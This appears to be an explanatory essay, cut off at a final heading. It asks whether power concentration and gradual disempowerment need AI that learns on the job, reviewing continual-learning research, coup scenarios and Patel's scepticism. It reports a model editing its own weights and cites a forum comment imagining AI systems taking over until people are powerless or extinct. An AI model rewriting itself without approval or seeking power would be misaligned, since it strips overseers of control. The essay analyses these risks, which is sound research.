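# Power concentration and gradual disempowerment with AI that does not learn on the job

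## What it means for an AI system not to learn on the job

Power concentration and gradual disempowerment are two harms that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause society without any AI system rebelling. Power concentration means that a small group, such as a head of government and loyal officials, takes or keeps control of a country because AI does work that once required many people's cooperation. Gradual disempowerment is the slow and perhaps irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

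Power concentration and gradual disempowerment are both structural risks, meaning that the harm arises from how people and institutions use AI and compete with one another. The danger comes from what operators ask an AI system to do and what competition pushes them to hand over to it, so it can arise even when the system does exactly what they ask. This differs from an AI system seizing power for itself, where the danger comes from the system pursuing aims its operators oppose.

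A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, does not learn from its work as an employee does. A new official who gets a case wrong hears about it and handles the next one better, but a model will make the same error in its next conversation unless somebody changes something. For this reason, some people doubt that today's AI could do much harm by concentrating power or gradually disempowering people. How strong this reason is depends on what "does not learn" means, and the phrase covers several different arrangements.

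### Training, weights and use

A language model is a large formula that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the formula again until the answer is complete. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer runs the formula on a passage, measures how badly it predicted the next token, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the error, ∇L points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. After an enormous number of steps, the weights hold the grammar, facts and skills the model has learned. Developers then usually train it further, partly on people's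 ratings of its answers, to shape how it behaves.

After that the supplier, the company that trains and hosts the model, freezes the weights and deploys the model. In a conversation, the finished formula takes in text x and produces text y, which depends on x and θ. No step in this process computes an error or changes θ. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job leaves its weights unchanged. Freezing the weights also protects the model, since people with bad intentions could otherwise train a shared model into racism one message at a time.

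A model can still learn within a single conversation. If a user corrects it, the next reply will usually respect the correction, because the software feeds the whole conversation back into the model each time. Researchers call this in-context learning. The amount of text a model can take in at once, its context window, is limited. By early 2026 several models accepted between one and two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels. But what the model learns this way doesn't last. As the MIT EECS article *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* puts it, "the knowledge disappears before the next conversation". *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares the condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

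### Four versions of one automated clerk

Suppose a city office uses a language model to draft decisions on housing support. A claimant who picks fruit earns well in summer and almost nothing in winter. The model drafts a refusal based on her latest payslip, from August. A supervisor catches the mistake. The rules require the office to average a seasonal worker's income over twelve months.

In the simplest arrangement, the office uses a fixed-weight model with nothing attached to it. The supervisor types in the correction, the model redrafts the decision, and the fruit-picker gets her money. The next morning a ski instructor applies with a payslip from February, and in a fresh session the model makes the same mistake. It will keep making it just as often, however many times the supervisor corrects it. Copies of the model in other offices make the mistake too, since they have the same weights.

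Now the office adds some ordinary software around the same model. One program saves the supervisor's correction to a notes file. Another searches the rulebook and past decisions for passages relevant to the claim, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The software adds the notes and passages to the model's input before it drafts anything, and a long context window leaves room for the claimant's entire file. The ski instructor gets the right decision. The weights are the same as before, and only the input x has grown. Chatbots that seem to remember their users work this way. Transformer describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model can consult much as it would a link or an attachment.

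An AI system that relies on notes instead of learning has some strengths. One note can reach every copy of the model at once, and a person can read, fix or delete it. But notes become harder to use as they accumulate. A model handling claims with four thousand corrections, some of them in conflict, has to work out which ones apply to each claim, and the notes don't make it any better at doing so.

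Another remedy is retraining. Every few months the supplier trains a new version, perhaps on data that include cases like the fruit-picker's, and the office switches to it. The new version may average seasonal income without needing a note. The January model did not change while it was in use, and the June model is a different set of weights, so the system improves although no deployed copy does. Training from scratch on old and new data together is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to continue training an existing model on new data with some of the old mixed in, or to freeze the base model and train a small layer of extra weights on top of it. In every case the supplier decides when to update the model and what goes into the update, which gives it power over the office.

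In the last arrangement the weights change during use. The supervisor's correction adjusts θ, so a slightly different formula processes the next claim. The lesson takes up no room in the input. If the method works well, the lesson also applies to people the supervisor never mentioned, such as a musician who earns most of his income in December. After six months, the copies in two offices differ from each other and from the model the supplier tested before release. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that safety tests done before deployment may not stay valid for a model that keeps learning.

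Frequent retraining can resemble a model changing during use. Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, has updated its model from customers' sessions as often as every five hours, so a programmer may use two versions in one workday. This is still retraining, because the company trains a new version and swaps it in.

### Where the line falls

AI that does not learn on the job, or fixed-weight AI, is AI whose weights stay the same while it works. The term covers systems that work without notes, systems that keep notes, and systems that the supplier replaces every few months. It excludes only systems whose weights change in use.

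Continual learning, the researchers' name for learning on the job, comes in degrees, so the line between systems that have it and systems that don't is a convention, and the clerk with notes is close to that line. A system learns continually to the extent that it keeps undergoing lasting changes while in use, gains useful knowledge and skills efficiently through those changes, and does not catastrophically forget what it could do before. Learning efficiently means learning from little experience. A human clerk needs to hear about seasonal workers only once or twice, so a system that needs ten thousand corrected claims has not learned as she does. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when new training overwrites the weights that held them. In the Google Research post *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) treat it as the central obstacle to continual learning.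 An automated clerk that mastered seasonal income but lost the disability rules in the process would fail this condition however fast it learned. People forget too, but gradually, and mostly what they no longer use.

A notes file passes part of this test, because it lasts and adding to it overwrites nothing in the weights. But it adds mostly facts and instructions, and much less of the practised judgement that a person builds up over years. The clerk with notes is therefore a weak continual learner, and whether weak continual learning is enough for most office work is one of the main points in dispute.

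The parts of the definition are also hard to satisfy together. Methods that store lessons as text adapt quickly to a new task but tend to do worse on later ones. Methods that train a model to imitate its own better-informed answers retain what they have learned but struggle to replace outdated facts, such as last year's income limit in a benefits office. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a stricter standard. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from whatever it encountered and work out for itself what problem it was facing. People currently do both for AI systems.

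### The technology in late 2026

The AI systems an office can buy in late 2026 adapt through a combination of stored notes and retraining. Chatbots keep databases about their users, and coding assistants load files of instructions and past lessons at the start of a session. With few exceptions, updating a model's weights during use is still limited to research labs, and forecasts of when it will reach ordinary products differ by years.

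In October, Google Research (2026) presented on its site a "sleep" method in which a model alternates between waking and sleeping. While awake, the model takes in text and stores the new information in parts that change quickly. During sleep, it takes in nothing from outside. The procedure unlocks a small set of unused weights in a slower-changing part of the model and trains only those, so that the enlarged model reproduces what the earlier one could do with the recent information still at hand. The older weights in the slower part stay frozen, which guards against forgetting, and the temporary store is then cleared for reuse. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model generates practice texts and trains on a filtered set, mainly those likely to improve it most.

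Behrouz and colleagues tested this on several tasks. In one, a model had to translate into English from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from its training. When it was given the two languages one after the other, in-context learning lost most of its gains, while the version with three rounds of consolidation did nearly as well as a model given only one. In another task, the model took in 200 passages and then answered 974 questions about them without being able to see them. The original model got 31.9 per cent right, plain further training raised that to 32.0, and the best sleep version reached 46.2. The gain is large, but the model still missed more than half the questions. It is also a modest advance over an earlier MIT method, in which a model writes its own training material, which reached 43.2 per cent.

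The maths experiments used open models of 1.7 and 8 billion weights, which are small compared with commercial systems. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication that covered the October post, pointed out that Google did not say how much computing a sleep cycle takes, that no outside team had replicated the results and that the new facts came from documents, not from conversations with users. This last limit matters most for the benefits office, because the evidence suggests that a model could absorb a new rulebook overnight, but not yet that it could absorb a day of a supervisor's corrections.

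The other study is more ambitious. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November preprint, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a programming workspace that blocked all ordinary training. The model could write code to change the weights, run the changed version up to 20 times and compare its answers with those of the original. In the main experiment, the software then tested the edit once on reserved problems, and the model submitted or withdrew the edit.

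Five of the first eight such sessions ended in withdrawal. The best of the three submitted edits raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 problems that the model had not seen. It added 0.5 to one group of settings in every layer of a certain type. With this edit, fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. In one case the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit the length limit. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting an existing fault, and nothing in the experiment resembles learning a new rule such as the twelve-month average. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

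The same model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten a small block of the copy's weights with noise, after which it solved no problems. The model was told only that some values were corrupt. It traced the fault to the right part and capped the extreme values, and the copy recovered to 33 per cent on maths problems, against 58.5 for the undamaged model. Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted a change to itself that cut its score from 47.5 per cent to zero.

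All of this evidence comes from one team and one model family, and most of it from mathematics. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the Rio Times' automated newsroom, reported no independent replication as of 26 November. Fan and colleagues want a safety evaluation of every new version a model makes of itself, and a person's confirmation before anyone uses it. An office that followed this advice would have an AI clerk that could rewrite its own weights, but it would still receive the improvements as a series of approved versions.

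## The case that these risks need no learning on the job

Neither of the two best-known accounts of power concentration and gradual disempowerment lists learning on the job as a condition for either risk. Their reasoning starts with the people AI would replace. Suppose that forty caseworkers decide housing-support claims in a city office, and a new mayor orders them to refuse everyone from a district that voted against him. Some caseworkers will ignore the order, one may call a journalist, and the union may call a strike. They can resist because they have leverage, the influence that comes from rulers or employers needing people's work, taxes, service or consent. If the city replaces them with a fixed-weight model and a file of notes, they lose this leverage. The mayor no longer depends on their cooperation, even if the model still makes occasional mistakes.

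In general form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, service and consent.
2. AI can do enough of this work, cheaply enough, that institutions stop needing people.
3. Nothing in the first two premises requires an AI system to have aims of its own or to learn while it works.
4. Doubts about whether AI can learn on the job are therefore no reason to doubt that AI could take away people's leverage.

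If the argument works, someone who thinks AI will never learn on the job should worry about both risks as much as someone who expects it to start next year.

### How needing people keeps institutions serving them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the first premise. Kulveit and colleagues examine the economy, culture and the state, none of which has to serve people. Markets still support human trafficking, and states have seized property and carried out genocide. Yet all three have mostly given people a good deal of what they want, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute to two kinds of control. Explicit controls are things people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit controls exist because the system cannot run without people's labour and thought, so it has to keep enough people alive,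 able and willing to provide them. People seldom notice the implicit controls, because no society has ever been without them.

People implicitly control the economy through their work and spending. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee mostly for their own benefit, and customers buy it with money they earn at their own jobs. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour's share of national output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People also steer the economy deliberately when they boycott a company, go on strike or avoid working in an industry they think harmful. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of control. A harmful industry could use AI if too few people wanted to work there, and a union could not threaten a company that no longer needed its members. People without wages would have less to spend, so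 they would have less influence on what companies produce.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment that could result. In relative disempowerment, people may even grow richer, through shares or a basic income, but lose their say over where the economy is heading. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because machines put these to more profitable use.

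Culture has always needed people to carry it, and people shape it on purpose through teaching, criticism and moderation. An ideology can do terrible harm, but one that ruins its community tends to disappear with it, which has limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and read each other's output could keep an idea in circulation without human believers, and this limit would no longer apply.

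Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, defensive and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now take on a similar manner after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but if that training data is the reason, Sydney spread from model to model without any of them learning on the job.

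A state needs taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. Citizens control it explicitly through elections, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit control they have because the state depends on them matters more. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens gains when they are educated and productive. It cannot treat its soldiers' families too badly, since the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Officials use some judgement in applying the law, and occasionally one refuses an order. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police. If AI systems earned the revenue, flew the drones and processed the files, the state would have less reason to keep people content, much as has happened in some oil states that live on exports. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might also become too intricate for citizens to use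 without AI.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. On his account, countries that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies, so competition favored them. Once machines could do everything more cheaply, citizens would live on whatever share of the machines' output the state passed on to them, and they would have plenty of time to agitate for more. Duvenaud expects governments to restrict protest then, partly because so much of it would be hard to withstand and partly because the economy would no longer need people to move about freely and go to work.

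The historical evidence supports a weaker claim. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education, and democracy followed after two generations. Both cases fit the idea that a state's need for its people helps bring about rights. They do not show that the state takes those rights away when the need passes, since courts, parties and habits that arose for one reason can survive for others. This is why the first premise says only "partly". Duvenaud is also less certain than his headline claim suggests. He told Wiblin that he had no conclusive story for why people could not keep collecting a small share of the machines' wealth forever, and he called that outcome plausible.

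### How a loss in one system spreads to the others

One objection is that the economy, culture and the state keep one another in check. If companies stop needing workers, voters can elect a government that taxes the companies. If the state turns oppressive, writers and churches can turn people against it. On this view, people who lost control of one system could use the other two to regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the links between the systems work just as well in the other direction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking, and states have used their control of information to justify seizing citizens' property. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of that money persuading governments and the public to let it replace more.

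A repair can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose that AI takes over most paid work, and voters respond by electing a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. The fruit-picker from the housing office is no poorer than before. But she and other voters now rely more on the state's goodwill because it pays their income, and the state needs them less because it no longer depends on tax from their wages. Asking the government to protect culture from AI has the same drawback, because officials would then decide what people may publish and say.

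Competition also pushes companies and governments to hand work to AI at the same time, so a healthy system may not be available to rescue a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues support this argument with mechanisms and historical parallels, but don't estimate how often or how quickly a loss in one system spreads to another. Their examples show that checks and balances can fail to protect people, but don't establish that this will happen with AI. The same links have also let one system correct another, as when states regulated the tobacco industry.

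### Why neither aims nor learning seem to matter

In this account, the AI systems can be perfectly obedient. Kulveit and colleagues say that people and institutions following their own local incentives would be enough to cause the loss of human influence, without any deliberate action by an AI system. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which the AI systems follow directions throughout. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders, and its competitors copy it. Later, a company's board overrules its AI system's advice, and the share price collapses because the system had the better strategy. Government officials discover that they do not understand the systems running a public service well enough to change them.

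AI systems do not seem to need to learn on the job, because their skills can come from training. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group could seize control of a state with AI, note that a developer can spend a huge sum on training one highly skilled system and then copy it. Every copy starts with the same expertise, whereas a city has to train each new caseworker separately. They estimate that a person absorbing 10 tokens a second for 30 years would take in about 10 billion. The Chinese company Alibaba says it trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI attracts investors partly because developers can retrain a system quickly for new tasks. The supplier can therefore add new skills through retraining, without the copies in use having to learn on the job.

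The comparison of tokens shows that models contain an enormous amount of knowledge, but much of what a caseworker learns on the job was never written down. She learns, for example, which landlord invents tenants and which colleague in the tax office answers the phone. A notes file could hold some of this.

One commenter on an online forum about AI risk argued that even if AI never acquires continual learning, including the mild form of ever longer contexts, it would probably still be enough to drive an industrial expansion that builds more than 400 terawatts of data centres by 2050. That is about twenty times the rate at which humanity now uses energy of every kind. The commenter thought AI systems would be in an excellent position to take over, perhaps through mostly peaceful gradual disempowerment that would still end in people's permanent powerlessness or extinction. But the commenter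 also thought that, without continual learning, people might manage to keep such systems fairly well aligned during the expansion.

The comment gives no calculation for its figure of 400 terawatts. In its scenario, AI systems take power for themselves, which the argument from people's leverage does not require. The comment also assumes systems that already have general abilities like a person's. The commenter may well be right that such systems could transform the economy without learning anything further, but the comment does not explain how developers would build them without continual learning, which sceptics doubt is possible.

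### How capable the AI has to be

Kulveit, Duvenaud and Davidson also assume very capable AI. In gradual disempowerment, the change is gradual but the end point is extreme. Kulveit and colleagues say that people lose influence mainly because machines outcompete them in almost every function in society, including paid work, decision-making, art and companionship. In their simplified, illustrative model of the economy, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Duvenaud's argument about states also concerns AI that does everything people do at a lower cost.

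According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique that examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario among others, accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled at systems that handle routine claims but struggle with the rest, companies and states would still need many people, and the process Kulveit and colleagues describe would stall too.

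Davidson and colleagues write that all three of their risk factors for a coup depend on AI much more advanced than the AI of April 2025, when they published. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Part of the danger comes from the number of copies a company could run. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI worker needed no more computation than a brain, the company could run between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies. The number would be lower if an AI worker needed more. AI has improved considerably since April 2025, but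 even a billion copies of a system that cannot do a soldier's job would not replace soldiers.

The argument for both risks depends on how capable AI becomes, so doubts about learning matter here. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people will lose their leverage if AI can do the needed work cheaply. A sceptic can accept this and reply that AI that does not learn on the job cannot do that work. If both are right, fixed-weight AI will not take away people's leverage by replacing them. The sceptic therefore rejects the third premise, that nothing in the first two requires learning, because the second may require it. A sceptic about learning has no special reason to dispute that people lose leverage once institutions stop needing them, which is mostly a matter of politics and history. The sceptic doubts that AI can do enough of the work cheaply enough without learning on the job.

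Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* says that language models will probably need continual learning to be truly useful economically, which is a reasonable ground for doubting that these risks need no learning on the job. But it also says that extremely long contexts offer a way of approaching continual learning, and a fixed-weight model can have a long context. If that works, a model could gain much of the economic value of learning while its weights stayed the same.

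### A weaker version of the argument

AI can take away somebody's leverage without doing almost all of society's work. Davidson and colleagues note that a coup would not require a fully automated military, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stood aside. They also describe dangers that involve no military AI. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a government could enforce minor laws selectively against its opponents. It could also replace officials who might refuse improper orders with obedient AI systems, which would be especially serious in a body such as an electoral commission. Davidson and colleagues discuss these dangers as part of a world with very advanced AI, but much of the work involved is searching records, checking forms and drafting letters, which may not take superhuman ability.

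In a weaker version of the argument, the second premise is therefore only that AI can replace enough people in a few decisive roles. A role is decisive if the people who hold it can stop, delay or expose what a ruler or employer wants to do. AI has replaced enough of them when those who remain can no longer do so.

In the housing office, the mayor might keep four of the forty caseworkers to handle exceptions, the cases that an automated system cannot settle correctly and that need human judgement. The model only has to be good enough for the office to keep running without the other thirty-six, even if it does their work less well. A mayor who wants to punish a district may not care much about wrong refusals there. But the weaker version holds only if the remaining four cannot, or will not, block his order. If they handle all the difficult claims, they may have more leverage than before.

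The weaker version is easier to satisfy, but its consequences are less extreme. A small group might take control of a country by replacing soldiers, police or records staff with AI. This would not cause absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain basic necessities, because an economy that had automated only a few roles would still need most people's work.

People could still gradually lose some influence without AI replacing them outright. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they may win even when their work expresses different values from the work of people without AI. Important work could then drift away from what people value, even though people still do part of it. This harm is milder than the permanent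 loss Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Less capable AI might also be less help in solving the problem. 80,000 Hours is very unsure how likely gradual disempowerment is, and one reason it gives for not worrying is that advanced AI might help people deal with it. This is more plausible for the AI in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios than for a model that can sort a government's files but cannot work out how to make the government accountable.

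## The case that AI without learning cannot replace enough people

The best-known sceptic about fixed-weight AI is Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. He thinks today's models cannot do most people's jobs because they cannot get better at them, and that this will stay true until somebody builds AI that learns as a person does. His claims are about jobs, revenue and AI timelines. He says very little about political power, so his view does not show that people will keep their leverage without a further argument.

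### Why Patel still hires people

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking out clips worth posting and helping him write essays. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) These tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. His main complaint was that he could not coach the models to do better. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He concluded that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and improve a little each time.

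Patel compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. A student makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries, but nobody learns to play, however good the notes become. Patel concedes that models do improve within a session, and that after he has rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, their suggestions for the next one are often good. But when the session ends, a written summary loses much of what the model had picked up. His coding assistant sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

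In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem that would be easy to train a model for. Patel thinks this answer misses why laboratories employ biologists. Laboratories prepare slides differently, and each biologist makes a hundred other small judgements a day. Nobody would pay for a separate training run for each one, but a person learns to make these judgements from a colleague's explanation or from experience.

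Others attribute the slow uptake of AI to the time companies take to adopt any new technology. Patel calls this "cope". He argues that companies hire strangers all the time, and that an AI system with a person's abilities would be easier to take on because it could read all the company's files in minutes. He also compares the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year with AI companies' revenue, which he put four orders of magnitude lower. That gap looks too wide. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that his company alone had begun the year with annualised revenue of about 10 billion dollars, which is closer to three orders of magnitude below knowledge workers' pay. Revenue is also a poor measure of how many people AI could replace, because a model that did a job for a hundredth of the wage would bring in only a hundredth of the money.

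Patel is less sceptical in his forecasts than in his examples. In June 2025 he thought that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In December he estimated that human-level learning would take another five to ten years. After that he expects very rapid change, because copies of a model could pool what they learned across all their jobs.

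Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led AI at Tesla, is often cited on the same side. In October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would need about ten years to work like an employee or an intern. He said they were not intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, could not operate a computer well, and lacked continual learning. He based the estimate on his intuition after about 15 years in the field.

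Karpathy has since changed his mind about coding agents. In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026), although they had not gained human-like learning in between. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*, he still thinks they need people's direction, judgement and oversight. So at least one of his four obstacles, the lack of learning, did not stop agents from doing much of a programmer's work.

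### From jobs to leverage

To get from these views to reassurance about power, a sceptic has to add two steps. The whole argument would run as follows:

1. Most jobs depend on knowledge and judgement that people pick up at work.
2. A fixed-weight model cannot pick these up, and training it separately for every small task costs too much.
3. So fixed-weight AI can take over many tasks but few whole jobs.
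4. As long as institutions need people in most jobs, people keep their leverage.
5. So people keep their leverage until AI can learn on the job.

Patel defends the first three steps. He comes closest to the fourth in his conversation with Karpathy, where he suggested that when machines do 99 per cent of a job, the person who does the rest becomes the bottleneck and may earn much more, provided that few others could do it. He added that the pay might collapse once machines could do the last 1 per cent too. Patel does not extend this point about wages to votes, rights or the power to refuse an order. He also told Amodei that he was sceptical of "huge changes to the world" without learning on the job, but he was talking about economic activity.

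Karpathy, however, told Patel that the most likely result of advanced AI was a gradual loss of understanding and control, as people add automated systems everywhere and fewer and fewer of them understand how it all works. He imagined many competing systems, most of them working for somebody, while society as a whole no longer got the outcomes it wanted. So in his view, a decade of delay is compatible with something close to gradual disempowerment. Amodei thinks most of the economic effects of AI, and perhaps all of the consequences for national security and safety that he has written about, can happen even if AI does not learn on the job.

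The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because Patel's estimate is an average and doesn't cover which jobs would go. If a fifth of white-collar jobs disappeared, most office workers would keep theirs, but the losses might include thirty-six of the forty caseworkers in the housing office and the records staff of an electoral commission. The fifth step holds only for a limited time, since Patel's own forecasts would give people until roughly the early 2030s. That delay is useful, but it offers no protection afterwards.

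### Whether notes and long context are enough

The most common reply to Patel disputes the second step. A model with fixed weights can learn within its context window, and some people think this will do most of what learning on the job does. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He said a new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code and has what it needs. He also reported that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year.

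Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of almost everything a newcomer has to learn. He doubted that many other jobs have such a record. Much of what a caseworker knows does seem to be unwritten.

In February 2026, several writers on AI argued that notes and context might make up for a model's inability to learn on the job. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, reported that new coding agents had made him think the problem was easier than he had realised. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a large project, it looked through his earlier projects for similar problems. It would recall that a step that was easy to miss had caused trouble with a dataset two months before, and plan around it. Ball struggled to see how this differed from what an engineer learns over weeks or months. Samuel Hammond, another policy analyst, argued that the temporary store of results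 a model builds up while reading makes it behave as if its weights had changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that because suppliers release a better model every few months, a company that trained its lessons into the old model's weights would have to start again or stay a model behind. He expected notes and context to be "plenty good enough", and thought this would become clear within the year.

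In his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why the six months of experience an employee may need to become productive could not fit into a model's context window. He answers that the temporary store that holds this context grows with every token. In Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion weights, it grows by 320 kilobytes per token, whereas training leaves only about 0.075 bits per token in the weights, a 35-million-fold difference.

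Davidson and colleagues put a person's intake at 10 tokens a second, so a caseworker in the housing office would take in roughly 10 × 3,600 × 8 × 125 = 36 million tokens over 125 eight-hour working days. This is eighteen times a context window of two million tokens, and at Llama 3's rate the store for that one worker would take up about 11.5 terabytes. Engineers can already compress the store, and Patel himself does not think model design is the main obstacle. A caseworker also forgets most of what she hears, so a good set of notes could be far shorter. The calculation is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that a model could hold what matters, though it is a reason to doubt that it could hold everything.

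Models also tend to get worse as their context fills up. Amodei attributes this partly to companies training models on shorter texts than the models later have to handle, and he regards it as an engineering problem. Patel doubts that practice on office tasks would prepare a model to build a business from nothing if practice on short texts does not prepare it for long ones.

### Whether retraining can supply the rest

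The supplier might train the next version on whatever does not fit in the context. Patel objects that training needs far more examples than a person does. Cursor's feature for suggesting code edits uses over 400 million requests a day to learn one thing, which suggestions programmers accept. Patel knows of no product that learns different things for different customers, because a single customer supplies too little data.

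This objection is strong against retraining alone but weaker when retraining is combined with notes. Thousands of offices see seasonal workers, so a supplier could train its next model to use the twelve-month average. Only one office knows the landlord who invents tenants, but somebody there can write his name down. Neither method covers skill that is both local and hard to put into words, such as sensing that a claimant is leaving something out because she is afraid of her landlord. Patel is best read as claiming that most jobs involve a good deal of such skill. He supports this with his own experience and that of friends, but does not measure how much of it there is.

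A commenter on Patel's December essay suggested that running many copies of an AI could make up for its slow learning. Tens of thousands of copies could report which skills they lacked, build practice tasks and train the next version. Even if they needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, together they would learn a new job faster. The commenter made an exception for skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Seizing a government is similarly rare, so this way of learning would help more with the everyday work behind gradual disempowerment than with planning a coup.

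*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, responds to the objection that automating the economy would require millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought accepts this for today's methods, but argues that AI will first become very good at AI research and will then invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs. The method would carry over to ordinary jobs even though AI had developed it on digital tasks, just as the procedure that trains a network to play chess can also train one to play Go, although the chess network itself plays Go badly. After that, collecting enough data would be quick. If a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job.

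Forethought guesses that AI would then learn most work in competitive industries within a year. It expects highly specific roles to take longer, because AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. It also admits that companies may refuse to share their data. The forecast doesn't cover employers without competitors, such as a city housing office.

Forethought's answer gives little support to the view that today's fixed-weight models are enough. Forethought concedes Patel's point about current methods and grants that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, on which everything else depends. But it distinguishes learning efficiently from learning on the job, which sceptics tend to conflate. With an efficient learning method, a supplier could train a model on recordings of caseworkers and then freeze it, and the model would know the job without ever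 learning on it.

### A small survey of researchers

A 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, conducted for a series of posts on continual learning and described there as fairly low-effort, drew ten replies. One was only for private feedback, and all the questions were optional. Five of the seven who answered put the chance of widespread continual learners within three years below 50 per cent, and three of the seven put it below 30. Yet four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI would be a continual learner. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that could do, by itself, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or account for more than half of the world's wages.

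The second result does not show that Patel is right, because respondents could expect the first such AI to learn on the job and still think AI could get there without doing so. So few people answered that one more respondent could have brought either majority close to a tie. Answers to each forecasting question also spanned 70 percentage points. Some of this spread may come from the wording, since two comments objected that the definition seemed to require changes to the weights and to exclude a model that writes down skills for itself. Better-known forecasters are no closer to agreement. In June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two.

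### What longer tasks show

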